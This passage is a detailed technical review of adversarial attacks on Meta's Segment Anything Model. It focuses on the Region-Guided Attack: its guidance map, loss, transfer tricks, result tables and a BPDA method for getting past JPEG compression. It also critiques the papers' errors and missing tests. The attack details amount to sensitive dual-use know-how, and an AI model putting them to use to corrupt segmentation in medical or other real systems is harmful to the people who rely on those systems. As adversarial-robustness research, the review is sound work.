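$$c \leftarrow c + \big(R_1 \cdot \mathrm{Dilate}(M_j, n)\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}[c = 0]$$

The indicator 𝟙[*c* = 0] restricts the paint to pixels that are still black. For each large region, the attack lays a grid of square blocks over the mask, with the grid size as the side of a block. Every block *B* that contains at least one pixel of the region receives its own random colour *R*₂:

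$$c \leftarrow c + \big(R_2 \cdot B\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}[c = 0]$$

The colours have no meaning. They presumably put sharp edges between neighbouring patches, so that the encoder's features for the map resemble those of a scene with regions in the same places. One could check this simply by running SAM on the map and seeing whether its masks follow the patches, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing so.

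A pixel keeps the first colour it receives, so the order of painting matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues explain in a figure caption that small regions are painted first and large ones later, mostly as background. Their printed algorithm omits this rule and processes the masks in whatever order they arrive. The preprint, *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model (SAM)* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024), has the same algorithm but lacks the caption.

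In an image of a bird against the sky, the order in which the attack paints the regions determines whether the bird's patch can grow. If the attack paints the bird first, the bird's patch spreads over the surrounding sky, and the blocks of sky fill the rest. If it paints the sky first, the blocks take up all the pixels around the bird, so the bird's patch cannot grow. An implementation based only on the printed algorithm could therefore fail to enlarge any small object that lies against a large region.

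### A worked example

For an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the default *γ* gives a grid size of 102 pixels and a threshold of 10,404 pixels between small and large regions. The default for *n* is 100. The table shows what the map contains for five regions, assuming that each dilation adds one pixel on every side and keeps square corners, and that no other region gets in the way. The last column compares one coloured patch with the original region.

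| Region (pixels) | Area (pixels) | Treatment | Patches in the map | IoU of one patch with the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, 40 × 40 | 1,600 | enlarged | one of 240 × 240 | 0.03 |
| Horizontal strip, 1000 × 5 | 5,000 | enlarged | one of 1024 × 205 | 0.02 |
| Object, 102 × 102 | 10,404 | enlarged | one of 302 × 302 | 0.11 |
| Region of 204 × 204, aligned with the grid | 41,616 | cut up | 4 of 102 × 102 | 0.25 |
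| Region of 510 × 510, aligned with the grid | 260,100 | cut up | 25 of 102 × 102 | 0.04 |

The map reverses the order of sizes. The small object becomes a patch of 57,600 pixels, 36 times its original area, while no piece of the largest region exceeds 10,404 pixels. Because the rule depends only on area, a cable or lane marking also counts as small. The strip in the table grows to fill a fifth of the image.

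The treatment changes abruptly at the size limit. A square with a side of 102 pixels grows to 302 pixels. A square with a side of 103 pixels counts as large, and if one of its corners lies on a corner of the grid, the grid divides it into one full block and three slivers a pixel wide. The block has an IoU of 0.98 with the square, so the map leaves the region almost unchanged. A full block has an IoU of 0.10 or less with its region only if the region covers at least ten times the area of a block, or about 10% of the image. Regions that cover between 1% and 10% of the image are often distorted less than smaller or larger ones.

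Small regions also interfere with each other because their patches overlap. Eighteen non-overlapping patches of 240 by 240 pixels would nearly fill the image, and SAM returns about 100 masks for a typical photograph. If two 40-pixel objects sit side by side with a 60-pixel gap, the first patch extends 100 pixels to the right of its object and completely covers the second object. The second colour is left with a strip 100 pixels wide on the far side, which contains none of the second object. The map therefore shows both objects in one colour, next to a region that corresponds to neither.

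Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they want small regions to merge. They say the map is meant to split large regions and merge small ones, but later warn that too many dilations cause unintended merging. At 100 iterations, the patches of two small objects merge if the objects are less than 200 pixels apart. Their warning that a high *n* could make the perturbation too obvious is doubtful, because the bound of 8/255 limits the change to the photograph whatever the map looks like.

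Raising *γ* raises both the limit and the block size. At 0.05, the blocks are 51 pixels wide and high, and the attack cuts the 510 by 510 pixel region into 100 pieces. At 0.2, the blocks are 204 pixels wide and high and the limit is 41,616 pixels, so the attack enlarges a 150 by 150 pixel region that it would cut up at the default setting.

The number of dilations, by contrast, does not scale with the image. On a 512 by 512 pixel image, the same 100 iterations would turn the 40-pixel object into a patch covering 22% of the image, compared with 5.5% in the example. The default therefore suits images of about 1024 by 1024 pixels, the size Liu and colleagues give for their test photographs. An attacker would have to change it for much smaller images.

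Dilation uses a structuring element, a small shape that determines which neighbouring pixels each iteration adds. Liu and colleagues call theirs "predefined" but do not describe it. The example assumes a 3 by 3 pixel square. A cross of the same width would cut off the corners and turn the 40-pixel object into a patch of 37,400 pixels, with an IoU of 0.04. A 5 by 5 square would add two pixels per side at each iteration and produce a patch of 440 by 440 pixels, more than a sixth of the image.

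It is also unclear whether the attack colours the whole of a block that a region only partly fills, or just the region's pixels within it. If the 510-pixel region lies half a block away from the grid lines in both directions, it touches 36 blocks but fills only 16. Colouring just the region's pixels keeps its outer edge in place. Colouring whole blocks extends it to 612 by 612 pixels, 44% more area, so the map would enlarge large regions as well as cut them up. The formula fits colouring just the region's pixels slightly better, since *B* comes from dividing the mask, but the text describes giving a colour to each grid block.

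### Matching features instead of masks

SAM's encoder turns three images into features: the photograph *x*, the guidance map *c* and the transformed copy of the perturbed photograph. Call the results *y<sub>s</sub>* (source), *y<sub>g</sub>* (guide) and *y<sub>a</sub>* (adversarial). With *S* for similarity, the loss that Liu and colleagues print is

$$L = S(y_a, y_s) - \lambda\, S(y_a, y_g), \qquad S(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|^2\,\|v\|^2}$$

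The first term measures how similar the perturbed photograph is to the original, and the second how similar it is to the map. The weight *λ* is 1 by default. The inner product ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies corresponding feature values and adds the results. If it runs over the encoder's whole grid of features, as the formula suggests, it compares the two images location by location, so the layout of the patches affects the loss. For example, a patch of colour in the upper left of the map affects the loss through the features in the upper left of the photograph.

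The squares are probably a misprint. Without them, *S* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The usual symbol for the length of a vector has a subscript 2, which may have been printed as a superscript. If the squares were intended, they would change the balance between the two terms. For example, if the map's features were twice as long as the photograph's, the map would count half as much at the same cosine similarity.

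The loss compares the features of a photograph with those of a painted image. It contains no masks, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the difference between SAM's initial segmentation and the desired wrong one. The painted image's features also reflect its flat colour and lack of texture, which are unrelated to the size of a region. The perturbed photograph can therefore become more like the painted image in colour and texture without its regions taking on the painted shapes.

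The guidance map therefore gives the attacker weaker control over the segmentation than the heart symbol did in the X-ray experiments, where the loss was the overlap with the target itself. Liu and colleagues also report no score for how closely SAM's masks match the patches in the map.

### Transformations, scale copies and momentum

A perturbation that fits one encoder too closely often fails on another model, so Liu and colleagues combine three techniques from attacks on image and face recognition.

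The random transformation comes from an earlier paper with the same first author. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *RSTAM*, attacked face recognition with a printed mask worn around the eyes, which made commercial systems mistake the wearer for someone else. At each step, their method shifts, rotates and rescales the image by random amounts, all controlled by a single number *β*:

$$t_x \sim U(-\beta w, \beta w), \quad t_y \sim U(-\beta h, \beta h), \quad \theta \sim U\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta\pi}{2}, \tfrac{\beta\pi}{2}\right), \quad s \sim U(1-\beta, 1+\beta)$$

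*U*(*a*, *b*) means a random number between *a* and *b*, with all values equally likely. A pixel at position *p* then moves to

$$p' = s\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & \sin\theta\\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}p + \begin{pmatrix}t_x\\ t_y\end{pmatrix}$$

The Region-Guided Attack sets *β* to 0.01, which on an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels allows a shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction, a rotation of up to 0.9 degrees and a change in size of up to 1%. The small range makes sense because the attack transforms only the perturbed photograph, not the original or the map. SAM's encoder divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a shift of 10 pixels leaves most of the scene roughly aligned with the map. With a much larger range, the attack would compare features from different parts of the picture.

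The scale copies come from *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and He, 2019). The method averages the gradient over several copies of the image, which has a similar effect to attacking several models at once. "Scale" refers to the pixel values, which each further copy halves, so the copies differ in brightness, not size. The method works because networks tend to respond similarly to these copies. Lin, Song and He were unsure why, but suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside many networks, may reduce the effect of the change in brightness.

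The Region-Guided Attack uses three copies of the photograph. Liu and colleagues say this helps against models that process images "at various scales", which suggests that the copies differ in size, but their algorithm does not show how they produce or combine the copies. If they follow the original method, each step averages the gradients from the photograph at full, half and quarter brightness. Forty steps would then require 120 forward and backward passes through the encoder, which would account for most of the computing time.

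Momentum, the third technique, carries part of each gradient over to the next step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \nabla_{\bar{x}_t} L$$

Here *x̄<sub>t</sub>* is the perturbed photograph after *t* steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* to steady the direction of an attack and help it escape points where no small step improves the result but better solutions exist farther away. The Region-Guided Attack sets *μ* to 0.4, so the influence of earlier gradients fades quickly. The previous gradient counts 40% as much as the current one, the gradient before it 16%, and so on. If all gradients were about equally large, the current one would supply roughly 60% of the total.

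The attack updates the pixels as PGD does, but with *g*<sub>*t*+1</sub> in place of the current gradient. The printed algorithm doesn't restrict the colour values to the range an image file can hold, whereas *RSTAM* restricts them at every step. Without that restriction, a white pixel could rise above 255, and saving the image would remove part of the perturbation.

The table lists the default settings. The values for momentum, scale copies and transformation range are missing from the preprint.

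| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity *γ* | 0.1 | blocks a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side |
| Dilation iterations *n* | 100 | how often the attack enlarges each small region |
| Weight of the map *λ* | 1 | moving towards the map counts as much as leaving the source |
| Perturbation bound *ε* | 8/255 | largest change to any colour value |
| Step size *α* | 2/255 | change per step |
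| Steps *T* | 40 | number of updates |
| Momentum *μ* | 0.4 | share of the old gradient that carries over |
| Scale copies | 3 | images per gradient |
| Transformation range *β* | 0.01 | limit on shift, rotation and resizing |

### An error of sign

The update as printed would defeat the attack because it adds the sign of the gradient, which increases the loss. The loss is the similarity to the source minus the similarity to the map, so it falls as the attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the perturbed photograph's cosine similarity to the source falls from 1.0 to 0.4, while its similarity to the map rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The loss then drops from 0.7 to −0.4. An attacker therefore has to minimise the loss by subtracting the sign of the gradient.

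Liu and colleagues add it. They also write that the goal is to maximise the loss, but the formula that should show whether to maximise or minimise it contains the operator "argmix", which does not exist. Followed literally, the procedure would make the photograph's features as similar as possible to those of the original and push them away from the map. On the next page, the article correctly describes the loss as moving the image away from the source and closer to the map. The preprint contains the same contradiction, so the revision before publication did not correct it.

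This is most likely a mistake in the write-up, not the experiments, because an attack that held the features in place would hardly damage SAM's masks, and the reported damage is large. In *RSTAM*, the loss also falls as the attack succeeds, and the printed update correctly subtracts the sign of the gradient. The plus sign may be left over from the standard formula for PGD, in which the loss measures the model's error and has to rise. Liu and colleagues state that their code is public, and it should show whether they used a plus or a minus, which structuring element they chose, and how they treated partly filled blocks. Readers who rebuild the attack from the article need to change the plus to a minus.

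### Limits of the map

Liu and colleagues name two weaknesses of their method. One is its handling of overlapping regions, which occur in layered tissue, multilayer industrial materials and semi-transparent objects. An attacker might want to distort one layer of tissue and leave the layers above and below it intact. The guidance map has only one colour per pixel, so it cannot represent this. As possible remedies, they suggest hierarchical perturbations and transformations that adapt to the overlap.

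The problem is more common than these examples suggest, because SAM's masks also overlap in ordinary photographs, as with a person and their shirt. If both masks are large and the attack paints the person first, all the shirt's pixels already have a colour, so the shirt does not appear in the map. If it paints the shirt first, the person's blocks fill only the part of the person outside the shirt.

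The second weakness is imprecision. In high-resolution medical and satellite images, an error of a few pixels along a boundary can matter, and Liu and colleagues concede that enlarging and cutting up regions is too coarse to produce such errors reliably. At the default settings, the map moves the edge of a small object by about 100 pixels, roughly seven times the usual limit of disagreement between human annotators on a 1024-by-1024-pixel image. A lower *n* would make the shift smaller, but the encoder summarises each 16-by-16-pixel patch, so moving an edge by two or three pixels would probably change its features very little.

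The map also does not directly shrink any region. Small regions only grow and large ones only break up, so the method does not suit an attacker who wants a tumour to appear smaller or a road narrower. Replacing dilation with erosion and leaving the large regions whole would give a map of shrunken regions, which the rest of the attack could use because the encoder accepts any picture as a guide. Liu and colleagues tested several other target images, including plain black, plain white and random noise, but not a map of shrunken regions.

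## How well does the Region-Guided Attack work, and how much does the guide contribute?

The Region-Guided Attack severely damages SAM's masks, but the guidance map accounts for only a small part of the damage. On SAM-B, the attack lowers the mean IoU from 82% to 27%, while the strongest earlier attack lowers it to 52%. Without the map but otherwise unchanged, the Region-Guided Attack still lowers it to 30%. The map mostly turns masks that were already bad into masks with almost no correct overlap.

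### The test and its scores

Liu and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 photographs of SA-1B, the dataset on which Meta trained SAM. They scored each model by comparing its output with the dataset's 98,875 masks for these photographs. According to *Segment Anything*, the paper that introduced SAM, the model generated more than 99% of the masks in SA-1B. The scores therefore show how far an attack moves a model's output from SAM's usual masks, which is not quite the same as its distance from human-drawn outlines.

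Liu and colleagues generated all perturbations using SAM-B, with a bound of 8/255 and 40 steps. They then tested the same altered photographs on six other models, so only the SAM-B result is formally white-box. The table gives scores in per cent, and the rival columns show the best score among eight earlier attacks.

| Model | mIoU: clean | mIoU: best rival | mIoU: Region-Guided Attack | ASR@10: clean | ASR@10: best rival | ASR@10: Region-Guided Attack |
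|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 82.01 | 51.53 | 26.64 | 1.75 | 20.79 | 55.22 |
| SAM-L | 85.73 | 66.07 | 28.63 | 1.26 | 12.27 | 52.09 |
| SAM-H | 85.97 | 68.96 | 30.98 | 1.12 | 10.23 | 48.82 |
| HQ-SAM | 79.10 | 49.56 | 20.61 | 2.69 | 20.89 | 59.20 |
| MobileSAM | 70.67 | 58.22 | 30.99 | 4.20 | 15.80 | 51.72 |
| EfficientSAM | 77.96 | 66.44 | 42.63 | 2.95 | 9.02 | 33.98 |
| FastSAM | 42.43 | 28.52 | 5.32 | 42.38 | 59.63 | 89.56 |

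The strongest competing attack is almost always UAD, from *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*. The one exception is on FastSAM, where an attack that uses the same perturbation for every photograph reduces mIoU slightly more than UAD does.

The Region-Guided Attack's lead is largest on SAM-L and SAM-H. UAD is much weaker on these models than on SAM-B, with an mIoU about 15 points higher on SAM-L and 17 points higher on SAM-H. The Region-Guided Attack's mIoU is only 2 and 4 points higher.

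The attack usually either ruins a mask or leaves a good part of it intact, so the averages describe few individual masks. On SAM-B, 55% of the masks end up with an IoU of at most 10%, 28% stay above 50%, and only 17% fall in between. The standard deviation of the IoU is 32 points, which is larger than the mean.

The comparison with rival attacks may be unfair, because Liu and colleagues apparently copied most of the rivals' figures from an earlier paper and do not state which prompts they used to test their own attack. Seven of the eight rival rows for the three SAM sizes match the table in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. A fresh run with new random clicks would be unlikely to reproduce every digit. The earlier test used five random clicks per mask and boxes of varying size, some 20% too small or too large. Reusing published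 results is common, but the comparison is fair only if the new attack was tested with the same kind of prompts, since a single click gives much less accurate masks than several clicks, even without an attack.

### How far the damage transfers

Most of the other models are closely related to SAM, which makes transfer easier. HQ-SAM keeps SAM's trained weights and adds a small module for finer masks. If Liu and colleagues used the version built on SAM-B, its encoder is the same one they used to compute the perturbations, and the test is not really black-box. The scores suggest they did, since the attack affected HQ-SAM more than SAM-B itself. MobileSAM and EfficientSAM have smaller encoders, but their developers trained them to imitate the features of SAM's encoder. EfficientSAM was still the least affected, with an mIoU of 43%.

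FastSAM is the least closely related model, a convolutional network that its developers trained on only 2% of SA-1B. Its mIoU is only 42.43% on clean photographs, and 42% of its masks count as successes under ASR@10 even without an attack. The attack lowers its mIoU to 5.32%, which looks like the most impressive result and does remove seven eighths of the overlap, but the drop of 37 points is smaller than the 55 points on SAM-B. The preprint by Liu and colleagues gave no clean scores, so its readers could not correct for FastSAM's low starting point.

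The missing baseline probably misled earlier researchers too. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* reports an mIoU of 28.83% for FastSAM under UAD, also without a score on clean images, and suggests that the small training set made the model sensitive to unusual inputs. But the score is low in large part because FastSAM does poorly in this test even on ordinary photographs.

A better test of transfer would use a model whose features serve a different purpose, but Liu and colleagues tested no such model. UAD failed to transfer to SEEM, a promptable model trained on images with class labels. The supplement to *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* suggests that SEEM's features contain information about classes, which SAM's features largely lack.

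They did not test SAM 2 or SAM 3 either. Both have different image encoders from the original SAM, so the results on SAM-L and SAM-H are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on them. SAM 3 also has to find the objects that a phrase names, so its features may pose the same obstacle as SEEM's. The published scores come from the team that designed the attack, and it is unclear whether anyone else has reproduced them.

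### What the guide adds

Liu and colleagues switched four parts of the attack on and off: the guidance map, momentum, the random shifts and rotations, and the scale copies. All figures are percentages.

| Parts in use | mIoU: SAM-B | mIoU: SAM-L | mIoU: SAM-H | ASR@10: SAM-B | ASR@10: SAM-L | ASR@10: SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.98 | 71.49 | 75.24 | 23.66 | 7.92 | 5.41 |
| Map | 45.71 | 70.66 | 74.54 | 32.83 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
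| Map, momentum | 46.63 | 69.98 | 73.89 | 31.67 | 10.19 | 7.42 |
| Map, momentum, transformations | 29.71 | 33.38 | 38.11 | 52.31 | 47.53 | 41.57 |
| Momentum, transformations, scale copies | 30.27 | 32.02 | 33.22 | 40.39 | 38.14 | 36.76 |
| Map, transformations, scale copies | 27.64 | 29.43 | 32.74 | 54.47 | 51.63 | 47.77 |
| All four | 26.87 | 28.27 | 31.15 | 55.60 | 52.66 | 48.81 |

The complete attack's scores differ between the two tables by up to 0.4 points in mIoU and 0.9 points in ASR@50, presumably because they come from separate runs. Differences of that size in the table therefore mean little.

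The random transformations make by far the largest difference. Adding them to the map and momentum lowers SAM-L's mIoU from 69.98% to 33.38% and SAM-H's from 73.89% to 38.11%. The drop is only 17 points on SAM-B, the model used to create the perturbation, so the transformations mainly help the perturbation work on other models.

Movements of at most about 10 pixels have a surprisingly large effect. Without them, the perturbation may depend on exactly how its pixels fall into the encoder's 16-by-16-pixel patches and on how SAM-B in particular processes them. Liu and colleagues did not investigate this.

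Adding the map to the other three parts lowers the mIoU modestly, from 30.27% to 26.87% on SAM-B, from 32.02% to 28.27% on SAM-L and from 33.22% to 31.15% on SAM-H. ASR@50 hardly changes. It rises from 71.59% to 72.99% on SAM-B and from 69.40% to 69.64% on SAM-L, and falls from 68.04% to 67.41% on SAM-H.

The map raises ASR@10 by 15 points on SAM-B and SAM-L and by 12 on SAM-H. It barely changes how many masks fail, but it makes the failures more complete. On SAM-B, the share of masks with an IoU between 10% and 50% falls from 31% to 17%, and nearly all of the difference moves below 10%. This may not matter much to a user who needs a usable mask, because a mask with an IoU of 30% is already useless for most purposes.

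Momentum adds one or two points at most. Without the random transformations, it even weakens the attack slightly on SAM-B.

A second experiment confirms that little of the attack's strength comes from the map. Liu and colleagues added the map to DIM, a general attack from 2019 that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. On SAM-B, the map lowered DIM's mIoU from 33.46% to 28.32% and raised its ASR@10 from 36.16% to 54.14%. On SAM-H, the mIoU fell by only 1.5 points, and ASR@50 again went down slightly.

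Without the map, DIM scores 33.46% on SAM-B, 44.23% on SAM-L and 47.79% on SAM-H, about 18 to 22 points lower than UAD. An older method not designed for segmentation thus clearly beats UAD, the strongest attack designed for SAM. Liu and colleagues do not comment on this, although it means that much of their lead over UAD comes from a kind of technique that was already available.

A result in the supplement to *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* is hard to reconcile with this. Adding DIM's random resizing and padding to UAD weakened it, raising the mIoU from 51.53% to 56.74% on SAM-B and from 68.96% to 71.25% on SAM-H. The two attacks differ in their targets and losses, and perhaps also in the strength of the transformations, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Finding the cause would require running both attacks in the same code with the same prompts.

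### Other pictures as targets

The map gives the attack a target and makes that target depend on the regions in the photograph. To partly separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues replaced the map with a black picture, a white picture, random noise or another photograph from the test set. The first row below comes from the previous table and shows the attack without a map. Liu and colleagues do not explain what happens to the loss in that case, but presumably the attack only pushes the features away from those of the original.

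| Target | mIoU: SAM-B | mIoU: SAM-L | mIoU: SAM-H | ASR@10: SAM-B | ASR@10: SAM-L | ASR@10: SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.27 | 32.02 | 33.22 | 40.39 | 38.14 | 36.76 |
| Black | 34.17 | 40.18 | 44.60 | 51.44 | 42.24 | 36.34 |
| White | 33.10 | 39.16 | 44.17 | 52.90 | 43.78 | 36.60 |
| Random noise | 32.15 | 37.22 | 42.28 | 46.73 | 39.96 | 31.36 |
| Another photograph | 30.05 | 34.27 | 36.89 | 48.64 | 43.59 | 40.79 |
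| Guidance map | 26.87 | 28.27 | 31.15 | 55.60 | 52.66 | 48.81 |

On SAM-B, using a white picture as the target raises ASR@10 from 40% to 53%, and using the map raises it to 56%. A white picture contains no regions, so most of the gain on this model doesn't come from enlarging small regions or splitting large ones, and any target seems to be enough to produce it.

The map is more useful on the larger models. On SAM-H, it raises ASR@10 by 12 points compared with no target, while a white target does not raise it. The map is also the only target that lowers the mIoU on all three models compared with no target. Black, white and noise targets raise it, by as much as 11 points on SAM-H.

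This is the best evidence for the guidance map, but it does not show that the regions matter, because the map differs from the other targets in several ways. It is full of sharp edges between flat patches of strong colour, many of the patches are about as large as a grid block, and their layout follows the photograph. A regular chessboard of random colours might work just as well.

The simplest test would be to use the guidance map of a different photograph, which Liu and colleagues did not try. The swap would keep the colours, edges and typical patch sizes, and remove only the connection with the regions that the attack is supposed to alter. If the scores stayed the same, SAM's initial segmentation would contribute nothing, and the attacker could skip that step.

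The guidance map transferred better than all four substitute targets, even though it looks nothing like a photograph. This result also fits poorly with the idea that a good target should resemble a natural image, which *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* offers to explain why some attacks transfer well. Among the four substitutes, however, the real photograph did transfer best, as that idea would predict.

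### Does the attack split large regions and enlarge small ones?

Liu and colleagues say the attack fragments large segments and expands small ones. Their scores (IoU and both success rates) cannot confirm this because they do not distinguish splitting or growth from other causes of lost overlap.

The evidence that the attack splits some segments and enlarges others consists of pictures. Liu and colleagues ran Meta's online SAM demo on perturbed photographs from three other datasets, with the noise bound halved to 4/255. They used clicks, boxes and the mode that segments everything, and they also prompted FastSAM with the word "dog". According to their captions, backgrounds such as the sky break into small regions, and small foreground objects grow abnormally large. The pictures show that these errors can occur in a system the attackers did not control, but not how often.

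SAM's segment-everything mode returns parts of objects even without an attack, so fragments in a picture are evidence of splitting only if there are more of them than before the attack.

A proper test would need a few simple counts on the same 1,000 photographs:

- **Area:** the area of each mask after the attack divided by its area before, with separate results for regions above and below the attack's size limit. The ratio should be well above 1 for small regions and well below 1 for large ones.
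- **Pieces:** the number of masks that lie almost entirely within each large region, before and after the attack.
- **Merged regions:** the number of original small regions that each new mask covers.
- **Agreement with the map:** the IoU between SAM's new masks and the patches in the guidance map, compared with the same figure for another photograph's map.

The counts should include the attack without the map, because any strong disturbance of the features may break up large masks. A mask can cover part of a sky in many more ways than it can cover all of it. If the attack splits as many regions without the map, the map is not the cause of the splitting.

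Sorting the existing IoU scores by region size could also test whether SAM's masks follow the map. In the map, a square region just below the size limit has an IoU of only 0.11 with its patch, while one just above the limit can remain almost intact. If the masks followed the map, ASR@50 would therefore drop suddenly at the size limit. A smooth curve would suggest that the map does not control the size of the regions.

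Liu and colleagues also varied the block size and the number of dilations. They argue that the map is less effective when these values are too low or too high. But they measured this with the same overlap scores, so even a clear optimum would show only which map damages the segmentation most, not whether SAM returns regions of the sizes in the map.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression discards fine detail in an image, including some of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues tested whether compression protects three models from the attack. They also tested an adaptive version of the attack, designed with the knowledge that the image will be compressed. All figures are percentages, and every row, including the first, presumably refers to compressed photographs.

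| Attack | mIoU: SAM-B | mIoU: SAM-H | mIoU: EfficientSAM | ASR@10: SAM-B | ASR@10: SAM-H | ASR@10: EfficientSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.15 | 71.37 | 64.75 | 6.02 | 5.05 | 7.54 |
| Region-Guided Attack | 60.07 | 64.17 | 58.54 | 9.95 | 9.88 | 10.39 |
| Adaptive version | 49.23 | 40.45 | 39.83 | 35.43 | 28.62 | 31.23 |

Compression removes most of the ordinary attack's effect. On SAM-B, the attack lowers mIoU by 55 points without compression and by only 7 with it. But compression also lowers the score on unattacked photographs from 82% to 67%. That 15-point drop suggests the compression was strong, but the article does not give the quality setting, so it is unclear whether the milder compression that websites commonly apply to uploaded photographs would also stop the attack.

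The adaptive version uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). JPEG compression rounds numbers, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so computing gradients through it gives an attacker no useful information. BPDA runs the model with the real compression but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

This restores part of the damage. mIoU falls by 18 points on SAM-B, 31 on SAM-H and 25 on EfficientSAM compared with compressed but unattacked photographs. Liu and colleagues write that ASR@10 exceeds 30% on all the models they evaluated, but their table gives 28.62% for SAM-H.

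The table also shows that SAM-B keeps a higher mIoU than SAM-H under the adaptive attack, even though the attacker has full access to SAM-B and the ordinary attack without compression damages SAM-B more than SAM-H. Yet SAM-B also has the higher ASR@10. These results could both be true if the adaptive attack destroys more of SAM-B's masks but leaves the rest in better condition. The article does not discuss this reversal. It also does not test the rival attacks under compression, so the Region-Guided Attack's lead over them may not hold for compressed images.

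## How do other attacks distort the masks of promptable models?

Most other attacks on SAM and its successors try to make masks disappear or become useless, and few try to change a region's size. *Attack-SAM* tries this most directly, enlarging one mask until it fills the image and also making SAM return masks of chosen shapes. It presents both results as example pictures. The other attacks are reported with scores, but these measure lost overlap and don't show whether the masks shrank, grew or moved.

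### Removing and enlarging a mask

A pixel belongs to SAM's mask if its score is positive, so an attacker who wants to remove the mask has to make all the scores negative. *Attack-SAM* does this by minimising

$$L_{\text{remove}} = \sum_i \big(\max(s_i, -10) + 10\big)^2$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of pixel *i*. The researchers chose −10 because background pixels often score about that. Pixels that already score below −10 add nothing to the loss. Without this cut-off, a background pixel with a score of −30 would add to the loss too, and the attack would waste effort on raising it to −10.

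With 10 steps of PGD and a bound of 8/255, the attack lowered the mean overlap with SAM's original masks to 4.9%. Without the cut-off, the same attack lowered it to 16.4%. One-step FGSM lowered it to about 48% with either loss.

To enlarge a mask, the researchers replaced the negative threshold with a positive one, *c*:

$$L_{\text{enlarge}} = \sum_i \big(\min(s_i, c) - c\big)^2$$

Every pixel in the image that scores below *c* now adds to the loss. The loss does not specify where the mask should stop, so the attacker can make a region grow but cannot choose how far. In the published example, a single click returns the entire image as one mask.

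An overlap score would hardly distinguish this result from removal. If an object fills 5% of the image, a mask of the whole image has an IoU of 5% with it, about the same as the average after the removal attack.

### Masks of a chosen shape

The same researchers then tried to make SAM return specific wrong masks. For these targets, they moved and flipped existing masks and placed circles and squares at random positions. They also used the mask from a different click in the same photograph and the mask of an object in another photograph. In one example, a click on a dog returns the outline of a cow.

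Copying a mask to a second place was easier than moving it, because moving it also means removing the original. When the click was on a dog and the target was a pair of human legs elsewhere in the photograph, part of the dog stayed in the mask. Chen and colleagues similarly found that in street scenes, adding people worked better than removing them.

These examples suggest that an attacker with full access to SAM can choose a region's shape, as Bortsova and colleagues did with the heart in chest X-rays. The X-ray study is much stronger evidence because it measured the overlap between the output and the target. In the SAM examples, the attacker also knows the click in advance.

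### When the attacker does not know the click

A perturbation computed for one click often leaves usable masks for other clicks. *Attack-SAM* reports a mean overlap of 42% when the user clicks somewhere the attacker did not expect. Computing the perturbation for 100 random clicks at once lowered this to 12%, and using 400 lowered it to 10%.

Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, applied the same idea to one part of the image. The "region" in their title is a rectangle in which the user may click, not a segment that the attack resizes. The attacker draws the rectangle around an object and tries to hide the object from every click inside it. Ideally, the attack would minimise the average removal loss over all points in the rectangle:

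$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim R}\big[L_{\text{remove}}(x+\delta, p)\big]$$

Here *p* is a random click in the rectangle *R*. Running SAM's decoder for every pixel would take too long, so the attack averages the loss over an evenly spaced grid of clicks. The test uses a random click, which will rarely fall on a grid point.

Shen and colleagues compared three attacks on 200 photographs from SA-1B, with rectangles a third as wide and a third as high as the image. The first is the method from *Attack-SAM*, aimed only at the centre of the rectangle. The second uses the grid of clicks. The third adds random changes to the image to improve transfer. They generated all perturbations with SAM-B. The figures are the mean percentage overlap with each model's original masks.

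| Attack | SAM-B, bound 2/255 | SAM-B, bound 8/255 | SAM-H, bound 2/255 | SAM-H, bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre click only | 20.56 | 4.28 | 59.58 | 43.95 |
| Grid of clicks | 2.99 | 1.52 | 46.32 | 40.75 |
| Grid and random changes | not reported | not reported | 45.01 | 9.34 |

On SAM-B, the grid matters mainly when the noise is very faint. At 8/255, a perturbation aimed at the centre already hides the object from most other clicks in the rectangle.

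Random changes to the image account for much of the attack's transfer to SAM-H. At each step, the attack adds a little noise to several copies of the image, converts each copy into a sum of wave patterns, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and converts it back. It then averages the steps computed on these copies. At 8/255, these random changes lower the overlap on SAM-H from 41% to 9%. Random shifts and rotations also did the most to help the Region-Guided Attack, a quite different method, transfer to SAM-H.

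The results on more distant models are mixed. At a bound of 8/255, the overlap was 57% on MobileSAM and 55% on the larger version of FastSAM. On EfficientSAM, it was only about 12% at every bound from 2/255 to 16/255. The effect of the perturbation should grow with the bound, so something else in the test probably explains most of that low score.

Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few attacked photographs to Meta's online demo. Some clicks on them failed to select the object, but others inside the same rectangle still worked. The researchers suspect that the service processes images before segmenting them, which would be consistent with the strong effect of JPEG compression on the Region-Guided Attack.

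*Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* describes a similar weakness in its attack, which tries to impose a chosen mask. The attack transfers to some extent but loses most of its effect on other models. The heart symbols in the X-ray experiments did not transfer.

### Pushing the encoder's features away

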